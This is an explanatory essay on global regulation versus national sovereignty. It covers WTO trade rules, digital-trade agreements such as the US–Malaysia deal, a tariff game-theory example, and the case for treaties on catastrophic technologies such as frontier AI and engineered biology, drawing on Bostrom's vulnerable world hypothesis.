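# Global Rules and National Sovereignty in Trade and Frontier Technology

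## What sovereignty and global regulation mean

Global regulation means rules that apply in more than one country, which governments usually make by treaty. National sovereignty is a state's recognised right to make and enforce the rules on its own territory, though people also use the term for its practical ability to do so. The two have been in open conflict since the 1990s, when governments began to accept trade agreements that limit their domestic laws as well as their tariffs. Critics on the left and the right object that voters have lost control of their laws. The same dispute has now reached artificial intelligence (AI) and engineered biology. Some people think only worldwide rules can prevent a catastrophe from these technologies. Others expect such rules to fail, to serve powerful firms, or to become a tyranny.

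A trade agreement that Malaysia signed with the United States in October 2025 could prevent Malaysian regulators from inspecting the code of every powerful American AI model before it is sold there. CCIA, an American technology lobby, compares the agreement's text with those of nine others in *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026). Under Article 3.4, Malaysia cannot require American firms to hand over source code, the instructions that programmers write, as a condition for doing business. Regulators may still demand the code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination" or a court case, and Malaysia also won an exception for software that runs critical infrastructure. But a check that every model must pass before sale may not count as a specific inspection. *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy* (Jones, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports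 that critics faulted earlier American agreements because they allowed access only case by case, which left no room for checks in advance.

Even a clear legal right to inspect AI models might not be enough, because American and Chinese firms make the most capable ones and their own governments may have a say in who sees them first. The Trump administration asked American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models before release with Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests them, and then dropped the request, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The administration had not published its framework for such models, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, listed whether firms could share models with foreign governments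 at all as one of the unknowns. Britain had not signed away any powers, but its testers still depended on a decision in Washington.

### Four senses of sovereignty

In the preamble to their *Agreement between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade*, which the White House published in 2025, the American and Malaysian governments affirm a "shared commitment to sovereignty". The term has several meanings. Its core meaning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty*, is supreme authority within a territory. In *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, the political scientist Stephen Krasner (2001) separates four meanings that people routinely confuse.

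International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states that a territory is an independent equal, able to sign treaties. Vattelian sovereignty is the exclusion of outside authority from how a state governs itself. Krasner named it after the eighteenth-century Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel, and many writers call it Westphalian. Domestic sovereignty refers to the authority structures inside a state and how well officials can regulate behaviour there. Interdependence sovereignty is control over the movement of goods, capital, people, ideas and diseases across the border.

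A state can have some of these kinds of sovereignty without the others. Krasner called sovereignty "a basket of goods that do not necessarily go together." Somalia in the late 1990s could not regulate its own borders, but it kept its Vattelian sovereignty as long as no foreign power tried to shape its domestic institutions. The eastern European states of the Cold War had international recognition, but the Soviet Union interfered heavily in their governments.

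A treaty therefore more often exchanges one kind of sovereignty for another than simply reduces it. The members of the European Union used their legal sovereignty, the power to sign treaties, to set up a European Court of Justice with authority over them all, and so gave up some Vattelian sovereignty. In return, a government often gains control. Krasner observed that rulers who cannot manage flows across their borders, or behaviour within them, sometimes conclude agreements for this reason. For example, a country may worry that a dangerous pathogen will escape from a foreign laboratory. Its border guards can do little to prevent this. If the country joins a treaty that puts inspectors in every member's laboratories, it lets foreigners into its own but gains some power over the danger. In the opening case, Malaysia used its legal sovereignty and gave up a little Vattelian sovereignty, while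 Britain's difficulty was only with control.

Krasner also denied that there was ever a golden age of sovereignty. The Peace of Westphalia of 1648, which people usually treat as the start of the system of sovereign states, had almost nothing to do with non-intervention. Vattel and Christian Wolff stated that principle more than a century later, the weak states of Latin America championed it in the nineteenth century, and the United States formally accepted it only in the 1930s. This history is good evidence against the claim that trade agreements ended an era of perfect independence, but it does little to answer the objection that a particular agreement gives too much away, because past breaches of sovereignty do not make a new one harmless.

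### Trade rules and safety rules

"Global regulation" covers two kinds of rules, and the distinction between them matters more than any of Krasner's. Trade rules are international commitments that limit how governments may hinder or discriminate against foreign goods, services, data and firms. In all ten agreements that CCIA compared, for example, the partner government promises not to discriminate against American digital services. Safety rules limit a dangerous activity or product, whoever is responsible for it. In the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, states promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and to stop anyone on their territory from doing so.

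A government can comply with most trade rules by doing nothing, but a safety rule requires it to act, because the rule's purpose is to make it police someone. The exceptions among trade rules include requirements, found in several of the ten agreements, to publish draft regulations and consult the public, including foreigners.

A person can consistently want fewer global trade rules and more global safety rules. Rules on where a country's firms must store their customers' data largely affect that country, so one may well think its voters should decide them. The same person may think that no electorate should decide alone whether a laboratory may work on a pathogen that could kill people on other continents. Dani Rodrik, the Harvard economist known for the claim that a country cannot fully have deep economic integration, national sovereignty and democracy all at once, holds a similar view.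 According to *Taming globalization*, John Alic's 2011 review of a book by Rodrik in Issues in Science and Technology, he wants looser trade rules together with networks of agreements on separate issues such as environmental protection and labour standards. The reverse combination is also coherent. A software exporter who thinks the dangers of AI are speculative and the cost of foreign regulation is certain has good reason to favour strict trade rules and no safety treaty.

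Both kinds of rule reduce Vattelian sovereignty, which is probably why people confuse them. Someone who says "I oppose global rules" might object to either kind, and evidence against one is not necessarily evidence against the other.

### Consent, withdrawal and delegation

Governments can record their promises in binding instruments, which create legal duties, or in non-binding ones, which set out what they intend. The US trade representative's fact sheet *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* describes the deal with Malaysia as "legally binding". Recent US arrangements with the European Union, India, Korea and Britain are looser frameworks for later negotiation, and in the British text the two sides repeatedly confirm what they "intend" to do.

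Governments have mostly limited themselves to declarations about the dangers of AI. At a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, they recognised particular risks from frontier AI and commissioned a scientific assessment. The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), found that most efforts to manage those risks remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are starting to turn some practices into law. A country can therefore have binding duties towards foreign AI firms but only a declaration about the dangers of their products.

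A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and signing is usually only the first step toward being bound. The agreement with Malaysia enters into force 60 days after both sides certify that they have completed their legal procedures. The United States signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among twelve countries, in 2016 and withdrew the next year. The other eleven suspended a few provisions and went ahead without the United States.

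States can also consent under pressure. Krasner distinguished contracts, which leave no party worse off, from coercion, in which a stronger state makes a credible threat and the weaker one ends up worse off. In its agreement with Bangladesh, the United States reserved the right to reimpose the tariff rate it had announced in April 2025 if consultations over a breach fail. Bangladesh gained compared with paying that tariff but probably lost compared with its position a year earlier, so whether it signed a contract or yielded to coercion depends on which comparison one makes. Much of the argument about whether trade agreements respect sovereignty depends on the same choice.

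States can usually leave international agreements. A member of the World Trade Organization (WTO), the body that has administered the main global trade rules since 1995, may withdraw on six months' notice, and a party to the Biological Weapons Convention may withdraw on three months' notice. Governments stay in trade agreements mostly because they would lose secure access to other members' markets if they left. The right to withdraw reassures people concerned about self-government but worries those who fear a catastrophe, because a state can leave just when restraint begins to work against its interests.

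Delegation means giving an international body the power to interpret the rules, inspect compliance or punish breaches. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology firms, wrote in 2023 that governments can sue one another in the WTO system, and that a government that loses and keeps the offending law faces sanctions until it changes course. Some trade and investment agreements also let foreign investors sue a government before a panel of three private lawyers. Under the ten American agreements, a government that thinks its partner has broken the agreement instead seeks consultations "when practicable" and then acts under its own law. Malaysia therefore avoids an international tribunal, but the US government judges whether Malaysia has complied. Small countries have sometimes preferred a tribunal for that reason.

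### From tariffs to digital trade

After the Second World War, governments planned an International Trade Organization to stand beside the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, but the US Senate would not support it. That left the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, which governments had meant as an interim step toward the larger organization. GATT members promised to cut tariffs and to follow the duty of non-discrimination, which requires them to treat all trading partners alike and to treat foreign products no worse than domestic ones once they are inside the country.

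Governments kept a good deal of freedom for several decades because the early GATT was full of loopholes. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan each steered investment to favoured industries in their own way. Successive negotiating rounds then closed many of the gaps. By the 1970s tariffs were generally low, so the remaining obstacles to trade were increasingly quotas, standards, subsidies and licences. Negotiators took up these non-tariff barriers in the Tokyo Round, which ended in 1979. In the Uruguay Round that followed, they moved on to services, including finance, and founded the WTO.

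This step turned trade policy into an argument about self-government. A tariff plainly exists to tax imports, but a food standard may protect consumers, a domestic producer who happens to meet it, or both, and someone has to decide which. Many Americans first noticed the change in the tuna–dolphin case of the early 1990s. The United States had barred imports of tuna caught by methods that it forbade its own fleet to use because they killed dolphins, and a GATT panel ruled the ban an unfair trade practice. Environmentalists saw the ruling as a foreign verdict on an American law. No safety rule was involved; the panel put a trade rule ahead of a national protective measure.

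WTO members began discussing digital trade in 1998 but made little progress, so governments turned to agreements among smaller groups (Jones, Kira and Tavengerwei, 2024, *Norm Entrepreneurship in Digital Trade*). The Trans-Pacific Partnership was the first of these to place a strong emphasis on digital trade. Its digital chapter became the model for the 2019 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, which added further protections for technology firms, including limits on governments' demands for source code and algorithms.

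The United States has since reversed its position twice. In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for such provisions to preserve policy space, the range of laws a government can adopt without breaching a commitment or suffering retaliation. The second Trump administration then wrote them into all ten of its agreements. Other governments kept negotiating such provisions throughout. In late October 2026 Canada and the European Union concluded negotiations on an agreement that *Canada's First Digital Trade Agreement* (Geist, 2026) describes as Canada's first standalone digital trade agreement. Officials were still checking the text and did not expect to publish it for months.

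### Frontier AI models

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, able to write, program, analyse and act across many kinds of task. Developers train the model instead of writing its behaviour line by line. During training, computers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to produce the weights. Regulators like it as a measure because they can estimate it before anyone knows what a model can do. It is a rough measure because, as Bengio and colleagues report, improvements come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, including letting a model calculate for longer before it answers.

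These details affect what a government can control. Weights can cross a border online, or stay in a foreign data centre while people elsewhere use the model over the internet. Many proposals for control start with the chips used in large training runs because these are physical objects in large buildings. The Malaysian inspection would reveal little about how a trained model behaves if it covered only source code. According to Jones and colleagues, thorough auditors may also need the weights, the training data and the results of the developer's own tests. Article 3.4 covers source code and "other proprietary knowledge", but its exception for investigations mentions only source code and the algorithms expressed in it.

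### Where people disagree

There are five competing positions on global rules. Defenders of binding trade rules believe countries prosper when governments restrain one another from protectionism. A second group wants global rules for technologies that could cause a catastrophe, because they think one careless country can endanger everyone. Defenders of national authority believe laws should be made by governments that their own citizens can remove. The anti-globalisation movements, best known for the protests at the WTO's 1999 meeting in Seattle, oppose integration on terms that corporations set, and many of them want different international rules rather than none. Supporters of limited globalisation, including Rodrik, would keep the world economy open but have fewer trade rules, so that national democracies can choose different policies.

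Some of this disagreement is about values, which evidence can't settle, but much of it depends on five questions that evidence can inform. Do trade commitments stop governments from regulating technology, or do the exceptions leave enough room? Can one country regulate a global technology alone? Have treaties restrained dangerous technologies in the past? If governments created global rules for AI, who would control them? And would the United States and China, whose firms make the most capable models, accept shared limits?

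## The case for binding trade rules

Every government is tempted to impose tariffs, because a tariff can make a country richer at its neighbours' expense. But if all countries impose tariffs, they all end up poorer. Defenders of binding trade rules argue that governments sign trade agreements because they cannot otherwise trust each other not to impose them.

### The tariff game

In a simple example, two countries of equal size, A and B, each buy one product from the other. Without tariffs, A imports 6 million units of B's product a year at $10 each. A then imposes a tariff of $4 a unit. The price in A rises only to $12, because A's buyers cut back and B's exporters have to drop their price to $8. Imports fall to 4 million units.

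A's government collects $16 million. The higher price costs A's buyers $10 million more than it brings A's producers, so A gains $6 million overall. B loses $10 million. It earns $2 less on each of the 4 million units it still exports, or $8 million in total, and loses another $2 million in gains from sales that no longer happen.

A has good reason to choose a tariff of $4. Suppose that each dollar's change in price changes the quantity A wants to import, and the quantity B wants to export, by 1 million units. A tariff of t dollars then brings A a net gain of 3t − 3t²/8 million dollars, which is highest at t = 4. A tariff above $8 leaves A worse off than no tariff.

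B has the same choice about A's product. The table shows each country's annual gain or loss compared with free trade, in millions of dollars, with A's result first.

| | B has no tariff | B has a $4 tariff |
|---|---|---|
| **A has no tariff** | 0, 0 | −10, +6 |
| **A has a $4 tariff** | +6, −10 | −4, −4 |

Whatever B does, A is $6 million better off with a tariff. The same is true for B, so both impose one and each loses $4 million. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

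A promise to drop both tariffs helps only if breaking it is costly. Suppose each country keeps its tariff at zero until the other cheats, then restores it for good. The cheating country gains $6 million in the first year and loses $4 million in every later year, so it is worse off overall by the end of the third year. But if the other country takes three years to respond, the cheating country first gains $18 million, which takes more than four years of tariff war to wipe out. This is why defenders of binding rules care so much about settling disputes quickly and dependably.

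The game assumes that A buys enough to push down B's price. A small country usually can't do that, so its own people bear the whole cost of its tariffs, and it would do better to drop them even if nobody else did. For small countries, defenders of binding rules offer a political argument instead. Producers who would gain from a tariff are few and lobby hard for it, while the millions of buyers who would each lose a few dollars hardly notice. A trade agreement gives ministers an excuse to refuse, and it gives exporters who fear retaliation a reason to lobby against the tariff. The argument is plausible but awkward to make to people worried about self-government, because the benefit comes from restricting their own politicians.

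A very large economy may do better in a tariff war with a small one than it would under free trade, so binding trade rules protect weak countries more than strong ones.

Defenders of binding trade rules often point to the 1930s. After the United States raised its tariffs in 1930, Canada and several European countries retaliated. World trade then collapsed, though economists mostly blame the Depression itself. The episode is better evidence that governments retaliate than that tariffs caused the collapse in trade.

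### Protection in disguise

A government that has promised not to raise tariffs can still look for other ways to keep foreign goods out. In the early 1900s Germany set a lower duty for cattle reared at least 300 metres above sea level that grazed for at least a month a year at 800 metres or higher. The law named no country, but it benefited Swiss farmers and not Danish or Dutch ones.

Safety and consumer laws give governments many more chances to protect local producers. Suppose a country bans cheese made from raw milk, which can carry dangerous bacteria. If local cheesemakers all pasteurise their milk and their foreign rivals don't, the ban shields the local cheesemakers from competition as well as protecting the public.

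Defenders of binding trade rules think the rules can deal with protectionist laws presented as safety measures without anyone having to guess at lawmakers' motives. A judge can ask whether the law burdens foreign products more than local products that carry the same risk, whether there is evidence of a risk, and whether another measure would protect people equally well with less harm to trade. A genuine safety law should pass these tests. Striking down a bogus one also helps local shoppers, who pay higher prices when it keeps foreign competitors out.

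### How the WTO tests a law

The WTO's duty of non-discrimination combines two rules, most-favoured-nation treatment and national treatment. Under the first, a member that lowers its tariff on one country's cattle must do the same for similar cattle from every other member. The main exceptions are for free-trade areas and preferences for poor countries. Each member also lists the highest tariff it may charge on each product.

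Under national treatment, a member could not ban imported raw-milk cheese while allowing the sale of local raw-milk cheese. The duty is narrower for services because, under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), it applies only in the sectors a member has listed, subject to any limits the member included with them.

A ban that applies equally to local and foreign cheese must still satisfy the Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures, which covers food safety and animal and plant health. The government needs a risk assessment that identifies the dangerous bacteria and evaluates how they could harm people who eat the cheese. It may aim for a lower risk than international standards do, but it needs scientific support for the ban. If the evidence is insufficient, it can impose a provisional ban based on what is known, but it must look for more evidence and review the ban within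 a reasonable time.

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers most other product requirements, such as safety rules for toys and machines. These requirements must not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate aim. A country can therefore set a demanding goal, but it has less freedom in choosing the means. For example, it can require tests to prevent battery fires, but if it insists that only its own laboratory may run them, an exporting country could argue that competent foreign laboratories would prevent just as many fires.

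These two agreements do more than ban discrimination. A food law can treat everyone alike and still fail for lack of a risk assessment. Defenders reply that a law can look neutral and still fall mainly on foreigners, as the cattle duty did. They have a point, but the risk assessment requirement may also catch a government that sincerely wants to guard against a danger scientists can't yet measure well. It therefore matters how much room the rule on provisional measures leaves for such caution.

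A member that breaks the main rules on goods can still defend its law under the general exceptions. It must first show that the law serves a listed aim, such as protecting public morals, protecting human, animal or plant life or health, or conserving exhaustible natural resources. For some of these aims, including health, the law must be necessary. The member must then show that it does not apply the law in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries in similar conditions, or that disguises a restriction on trade.

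The security exception is looser because it lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in matters of nuclear materials and military supplies, or in a war or other emergency in international relations. The United States argues that these words leave the decision to the country that invokes them, though WTO panels have disagreed since 2019.

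Only governments can bring a dispute. The steps are as follows:

1. The complaining government asks for consultations. If these fail to settle the matter, normally within 60 days, it can ask for a panel, usually of three people, to decide whether the law breaks the rules.
2. Either side can appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, which by design has seven members, three of whom hear each case.
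3. The WTO's members adopt the ruling unless all of them, including the winner, object. Under the older GATT, the loser could block a ruling by itself.
4. The loser gets a reasonable period to comply. If it doesn't, and the two sides cannot agree on compensation, the winner may ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's exports, up to the value of the trade benefits it has lost.

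The WTO cannot repeal a law or impose a fine. Retaliation makes a breach expensive, but the people who pay may have had nothing to do with it. *Bite the Bullet* (Hoekman and Mavroidis, 2013) discusses Fedon, an Italian maker of glasses cases that faced American retaliatory duties because the European Union had not complied with a ruling about bananas. The European Court of Justice rejected Fedon's claim for compensation from the EU. The European Commission still wants binding rulings. *The EU's Outreach to the U.S. on WTO DS* (2021) quotes a policy paper in which the Commission argued that such rulings give companies the stability to invest and export.

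### Why defenders see signing as an act of sovereignty

The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the World Court, held in 1923 that the right to enter into international engagements is an attribute of state sovereignty. Defenders of trade rules make the same point. An adult who can sign a contract has more freedom than a child who can't, even though the contract limits what the adult may do next. In the tariff game, two countries that cannot bind themselves lose $4 million each, and the power to make a credible promise lets both avoid that loss.

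Defenders add that a country can still choose how to respond after it loses a case. Its legislature can change the law, offer compensation, or keep the law and accept retaliation, as the EU did for years over bananas. The country can also leave the WTO.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks WTO judges can strike down national laws. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that a government's 1994 promise still binds voters who were children then, because they cannot change the terms unless many other countries agree. The freedom to accept retaliation is also worth much more to the EU than to a country that sells most of its exports to one large trading partner.

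### A court without judges

The WTO's power to enforce its rules has weakened badly since December 2019, when the terms of two of the Appellate Body's last three members ended, leaving too few to hear a new appeal. The United States, which had done the most to build the system, had been blocking new appointments. American officials objected on sovereignty grounds, complaining that the judges had created obligations governments never accepted and had treated their own earlier rulings as precedent.

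A government that loses before a WTO panel can now appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. The appeal cannot go forward, so WTO members don't adopt the ruling and the winner gets no permission to retaliate. A government that breaks the rules can therefore delay retaliation indefinitely. The EU, China, Japan and others have agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators instead, but the United States has not joined them.

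When WTO members met to discuss disputes on 27 October 2026, the agenda again included a request to let them fill the vacancies on the Appellate Body. It also listed eight rulings that the losing governments had still not carried out, according to Trade β Blog's *Why is a top trade publication reporting on a months-old WTO meeting?* (2026).

Some of the WTO's procedures for handling disputes still work. By the EU's account, reported in The Brussels Times' *EU defends stance as WTO panel finds limited flaw in anti-dumping investigation* (2026), a panel largely upheld its duties on Indonesian fatty acid and found one narrow breach. Governments also raise complaints in committees without starting a formal case. Of the 241 concerns that members raised in the WTO's goods council between 1995 and May 2026, 35% have reportedly been fully or partly resolved, according to the WTO's *Goods Council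 agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026). That share is modest, and some of those concerns might have been resolved anyway.

The bigger difficulty is that the United States no longer accepts the principle of equal treatment, known as most-favoured-nation treatment, in its present form. In 2025 it set different tariffs for different countries, which is hard to reconcile with that principle. The US Supreme Court struck down many of those tariffs in 2026, but under American law. At a WTO meeting that October, American officials repeated that reforming the principle was one of their priorities, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026). Defenders of the principle fear what would replace it. The trade scholar Robert Wolfe warned Canadian MPs that if trade breaks up into many small agreements, uncertainty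 and costs will rise for everyone, as Trade β Blog's *Why a stronger WTO is needed for a stable and prosperous world* (2026) reports.

### The moratorium that lapsed in Yaoundé

In March 2026, trade ministers meeting in Yaoundé, Cameroon, failed to renew the WTO's best-known promise on digital trade. Members had agreed in 1998 to "continue their current practice of not imposing customs duties on electronic transmissions". Ministers had to renew the promise at their conferences, roughly every two years. It had also lapsed in 1999 and 2003, when conferences collapsed over other issues, but members later restored it.

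WTO members never agreed on what the moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions covered. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) describes three readings. Some developing countries thought it covered only the signal, the "bits and bytes" that carry a downloaded film, which would leave them free to tax the film itself. Other commentators thought it covered products once sold in physical form, such as books, music and software. A mixed group of rich and developing countries held that it covered everything sent electronically, which would presumably include paid access to a foreign AI model.

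Many developing countries had opened few service sectors to foreign suppliers, and they feared that others would treat a broad moratorium as a promise to open more. Poorer countries also worried about revenue, because they depend more on customs duties and collect none on e-books. Some governments wanted duties to protect young digital firms because they could not afford the subsidies that rich countries use. Opponents of duties answered that they would raise little revenue and make software more expensive for local businesses, and that a sales tax on local and foreign services alike would work better. Jose notes that many developing countries lack strong tax systems, which weakens the argument for sales taxes. Customs officials would also find it very hard to decide what a stream of data is worth and when it counts as an import.

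The United States and several partners came to the negotiations wanting a permanent moratorium with the broad definition. Brazil, and separately a group of African, Caribbean and Pacific countries, proposed extending it until the next conference. India and South Africa had wanted it to expire but softened their position. By the end, the main dispute was over the length of the extension. The United States wanted it to last until the end of 2030, while Brazil and Türkiye would accept only two years.

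The US trade representative blamed those two countries for blocking a deal that 164 members supported. But in its *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), the USTR also complains that members could not extend the moratorium "for longer than two years", which suggests that a shorter extension was available but Washington did not want it. Because the WTO decides by consensus, either side could prevent an agreement.

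The failure also blocked other decisions. Ministers had settled on a plan to reform the WTO, but its formal adoption depended on a deal on digital duties, according to *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes* by IISD, a Canada-based think tank. Some developing countries had also tied the moratorium to a separate ban on certain intellectual property complaints that can be brought against governments even when they have obeyed the rules. Members did not renew that ban either. In May Türkiye said it would no longer block a temporary extension, but an October meeting of the WTO's General Council ended with no decision on the moratorium, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

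The moratorium was never enforceable, because WTO panels can hear complaints only under a fixed list of agreements, and ministers had made this promise in declarations outside them. A member that charged duties on downloads would have faced no case and no authorised retaliation. Yet no member did so in 28 years. Indonesia came closest when it created a tariff category for digital goods in 2018, but it set the rate at zero. Jose thinks the promise had some deterrent effect but that the practical difficulty of collecting the duties probably mattered more. If so, the moratorium's survival is poor evidence that governments keep promises when they could make money by breaking them.

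### The e-commerce agreement

Two days before the Yaoundé conference ended, a smaller group of members announced that they would go ahead with an Agreement on Electronic Commerce. The WTO puts their number at 67, while DFAT's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026), the joint press release from Australia, Japan and Singapore, puts it at 66. The difference seems to come from how the EU is counted. The WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026) names 40 participants, including the EU. Replacing the EU with its 27 member states gives 66, and adding the EU, which is also a WTO member, gives 67.

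The group includes China, Japan, Britain and Malaysia, and accounts for about 70% of world trade. The agreement requires members to recognise electronic signatures and contracts, with exceptions for their own laws, and encourages them to replace paper customs forms. It also places a lasting ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions between members, including the content transmitted. Unlike the American agreement with Malaysia, it has no rule against demanding source code. It will take effect once 45 members have ratified it, and the organisers consider mid-2027 "an ambitious but feasible target", according to the WTO's *Members discuss preparations to bring E-Commerce Agreement into force by mid-2027*.

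The group wanted to add the agreement to the WTO's own rules but could not get the required consensus. It therefore made interim arrangements, and the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, agreed to receive the ratifications. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) recounts that India and Pakistan asked on what authority she and her staff could serve an agreement that the membership had not approved, and that the United States said it is "not a WTO agreement". Kanth (2026), in *WTO*, quotes the trade law scholar Jane Kelsey, who fears that powerful members will now use the same method whenever they can't persuade everyone else. The WTO's secretariat replied that nothing in the organisation's founding treaty prevents the director-general from playing this role. Under its own terms, the agreement creates no obligations for members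 that have not accepted it, so the legal duties of India and Pakistan are unchanged. They object mainly to losing the power to stop others from writing new rules inside the WTO.

The United States has pursued its own initiative with more than 20 members. Jose describes a joint statement in which 23 members promised not to charge one another digital duties from 8 May 2026. She also cites an analysis of nine recent American tariff deals, which found that the United States obtained digital commitments by threatening higher tariffs on other goods, without opening its own market in return. The e-commerce agreement contains exceptions that a government can invoke to justify a breach. Jose warns that countries joining the 23-member statement, or some of the American deals, may be giving up that protection.

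## The case for global rules on catastrophic technologies

Supporters of global safety rules fear that an accident or attack that begins in one country could kill people in every other. Their argument has five steps:

1. Some technologies could cause harm on a global scale.
2. The harm would cross borders.
3. Competition punishes developers and countries that take care.
4. A country's laws do not reach developers abroad.
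5. Governments therefore need binding global rules.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, adds a practical reason. Companies in many countries help make AI chips, so governments will probably have to cooperate just to check compliance with an agreement. Only the fifth step calls for a treaty, and a person can accept the other four steps but reject that one.

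### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known argument for the first step is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

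Nuclear weapons were a grey ball because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had instead found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. If governments had banned nuclear physics, physicists would have guessed at the reason, and some would have worked out the method. The police could not have confiscated every piece of glass. Among millions of people with the means to destroy a city, a few would have done it, out of hatred, for ransom or to see what would happen.

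The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This is Bostrom's name for a world order with three features:

- States cannot watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from carrying out a serious crime.
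- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many pursue their own interests, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He describes four ways it could happen.

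| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from household materials |
| **2a** | Powerful states can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer |
| **2b** | A great many people each do slight damage for their own benefit | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
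| **0** | A technology has a hidden risk that its users honestly misjudge | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Engineered biology comes closest to Type 1. If five moderately skilled people could make a pathogen able to kill billions with a year's work, Bostrom thinks some group would probably do it within a few years. A race between states to build powerful AI looks more like Type 2a, though a model that taught amateurs to make such a pathogen would also create a Type 1 danger.

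Bostrom sees limited promise in slowing invention or improving people's motives. Delaying a few especially dangerous lines of research can buy time, but stopping all research would itself be a catastrophe. Making people kinder does little against a Type 1 danger, because one unkind person may be enough to cause disaster. He is left with preventive policing to stop individuals and global governance to restrain states.

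The policing could be extreme. Bostrom describes a world in which everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, and software alerts an officer to suspicious activity. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, governments could monitor everyone for less than 1% of world output. They would also need some way to deal with states that refused. This argument conflicts with self-government more directly than any other argument for global rules, because Bostrom considers even one refusal unacceptable when a pathogen could kill billions, even if the refusing country's constitution protects privacy.

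Bostrom admits serious dangers. Surveillance on this scale could help despots survive rebellion, or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. A world government that fell to a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way to live. He also concedes that the hypothesis does not require legitimate institutions, since a single superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would be enough. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers.

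The economist Robin Hanson (2018) responded to an early version of the argument in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*. He doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned of the drawbacks of relying too much on governance. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question and argues only that nobody has good grounds to be confident it is false. That is fair, but a prediction without a date is of little help to a government deciding what to do this decade, so the case for rules now has to rest on evidence about particular technologies.

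For AI, much of that evidence is expert opinion. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences. Of the respondents, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Most gave a lower figure. These researchers know the technology well but have no record of forecasting catastrophes.

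A single natural pathogen can kill millions of people across the world, as past pandemics have shown. How much AI adds to this danger is less certain. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That was a good reason for caution, though the tests did not show that a novice would succeed.

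### Which harms cross borders

A pathogen that spreads easily between people would cross borders with travellers, perhaps before anyone had identified it. Someone could send the weights of a dangerous AI model to another country online within minutes.

Most harm from AI is domestic. If a bank's software unfairly refuses someone a loan, the bank, the customer and the court are usually in the same country, and voters elsewhere have no strong claim to choose the remedy. Countries can also protect themselves against some foreign dangers with vaccines, disease monitoring and better computer security.

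Supporters of global rules can accept both points, because they need such rules only for dangers that would overwhelm even a well-prepared country. But they do not always limit their case to such dangers. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) argues for worldwide governance partly because recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 to over 7,900 between 2019 and 2024. Many of those incidents involved matters such as privacy or transparency, which national law can often handle.

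### Why competition punishes care

AI developers face a problem much like the tariff game. A company that delays a model for more tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, and governments that see AI as a source of national power have a similar reason to hurry. One anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, expected firms to release models "even when internally they understand that outsized harms are probable". That is one opinion, but a company could behave this way without bad intentions.

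Suppose an early release would earn a developer $10 billion and add one chance in a thousand of a disaster that costs the world $100 trillion. The expected cost is $100 billion, so the release is very bad for the world. But if the developer bears only 1% of the losses, its share of the expected cost is $1 billion, and it can still expect to profit from going ahead.

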